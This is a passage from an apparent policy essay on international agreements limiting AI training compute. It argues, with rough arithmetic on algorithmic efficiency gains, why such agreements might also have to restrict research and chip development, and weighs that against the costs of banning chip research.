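The same arithmetic shows why they include research. Eight H100s can do about 10²³ operations in a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after about eight years a year's work on those eight chips could match a run that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today. At tenfold a year, it would take less than four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips or cover a very wide range of them from the start, because at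 a threefold yearly gain, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 took about 1,000 two years later.

Better chips would weaken such an agreement in a different way, by making a secret data centre smaller, cheaper and easier to power. If the limit counts computing power instead of chips, faster chips do not let anyone legally do more computing, but an agreement that does not cover chip research still becomes harder to enforce each year.

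A ban on chip research would be much harder to justify than a limit on large training runs. Medicine, weather forecasting and ordinary business also benefit from better chips, and inspectors can't easily tell which laboratory work will end up in AI. If Open Philanthropy's numbers are right, the delay from a ban would make people slightly less safe. A limit on training runs targets the dangerous step and leaves most other uses of chips alone. The best argument for also restricting chip research is that inspectors might otherwise become unable to enforce that limit.
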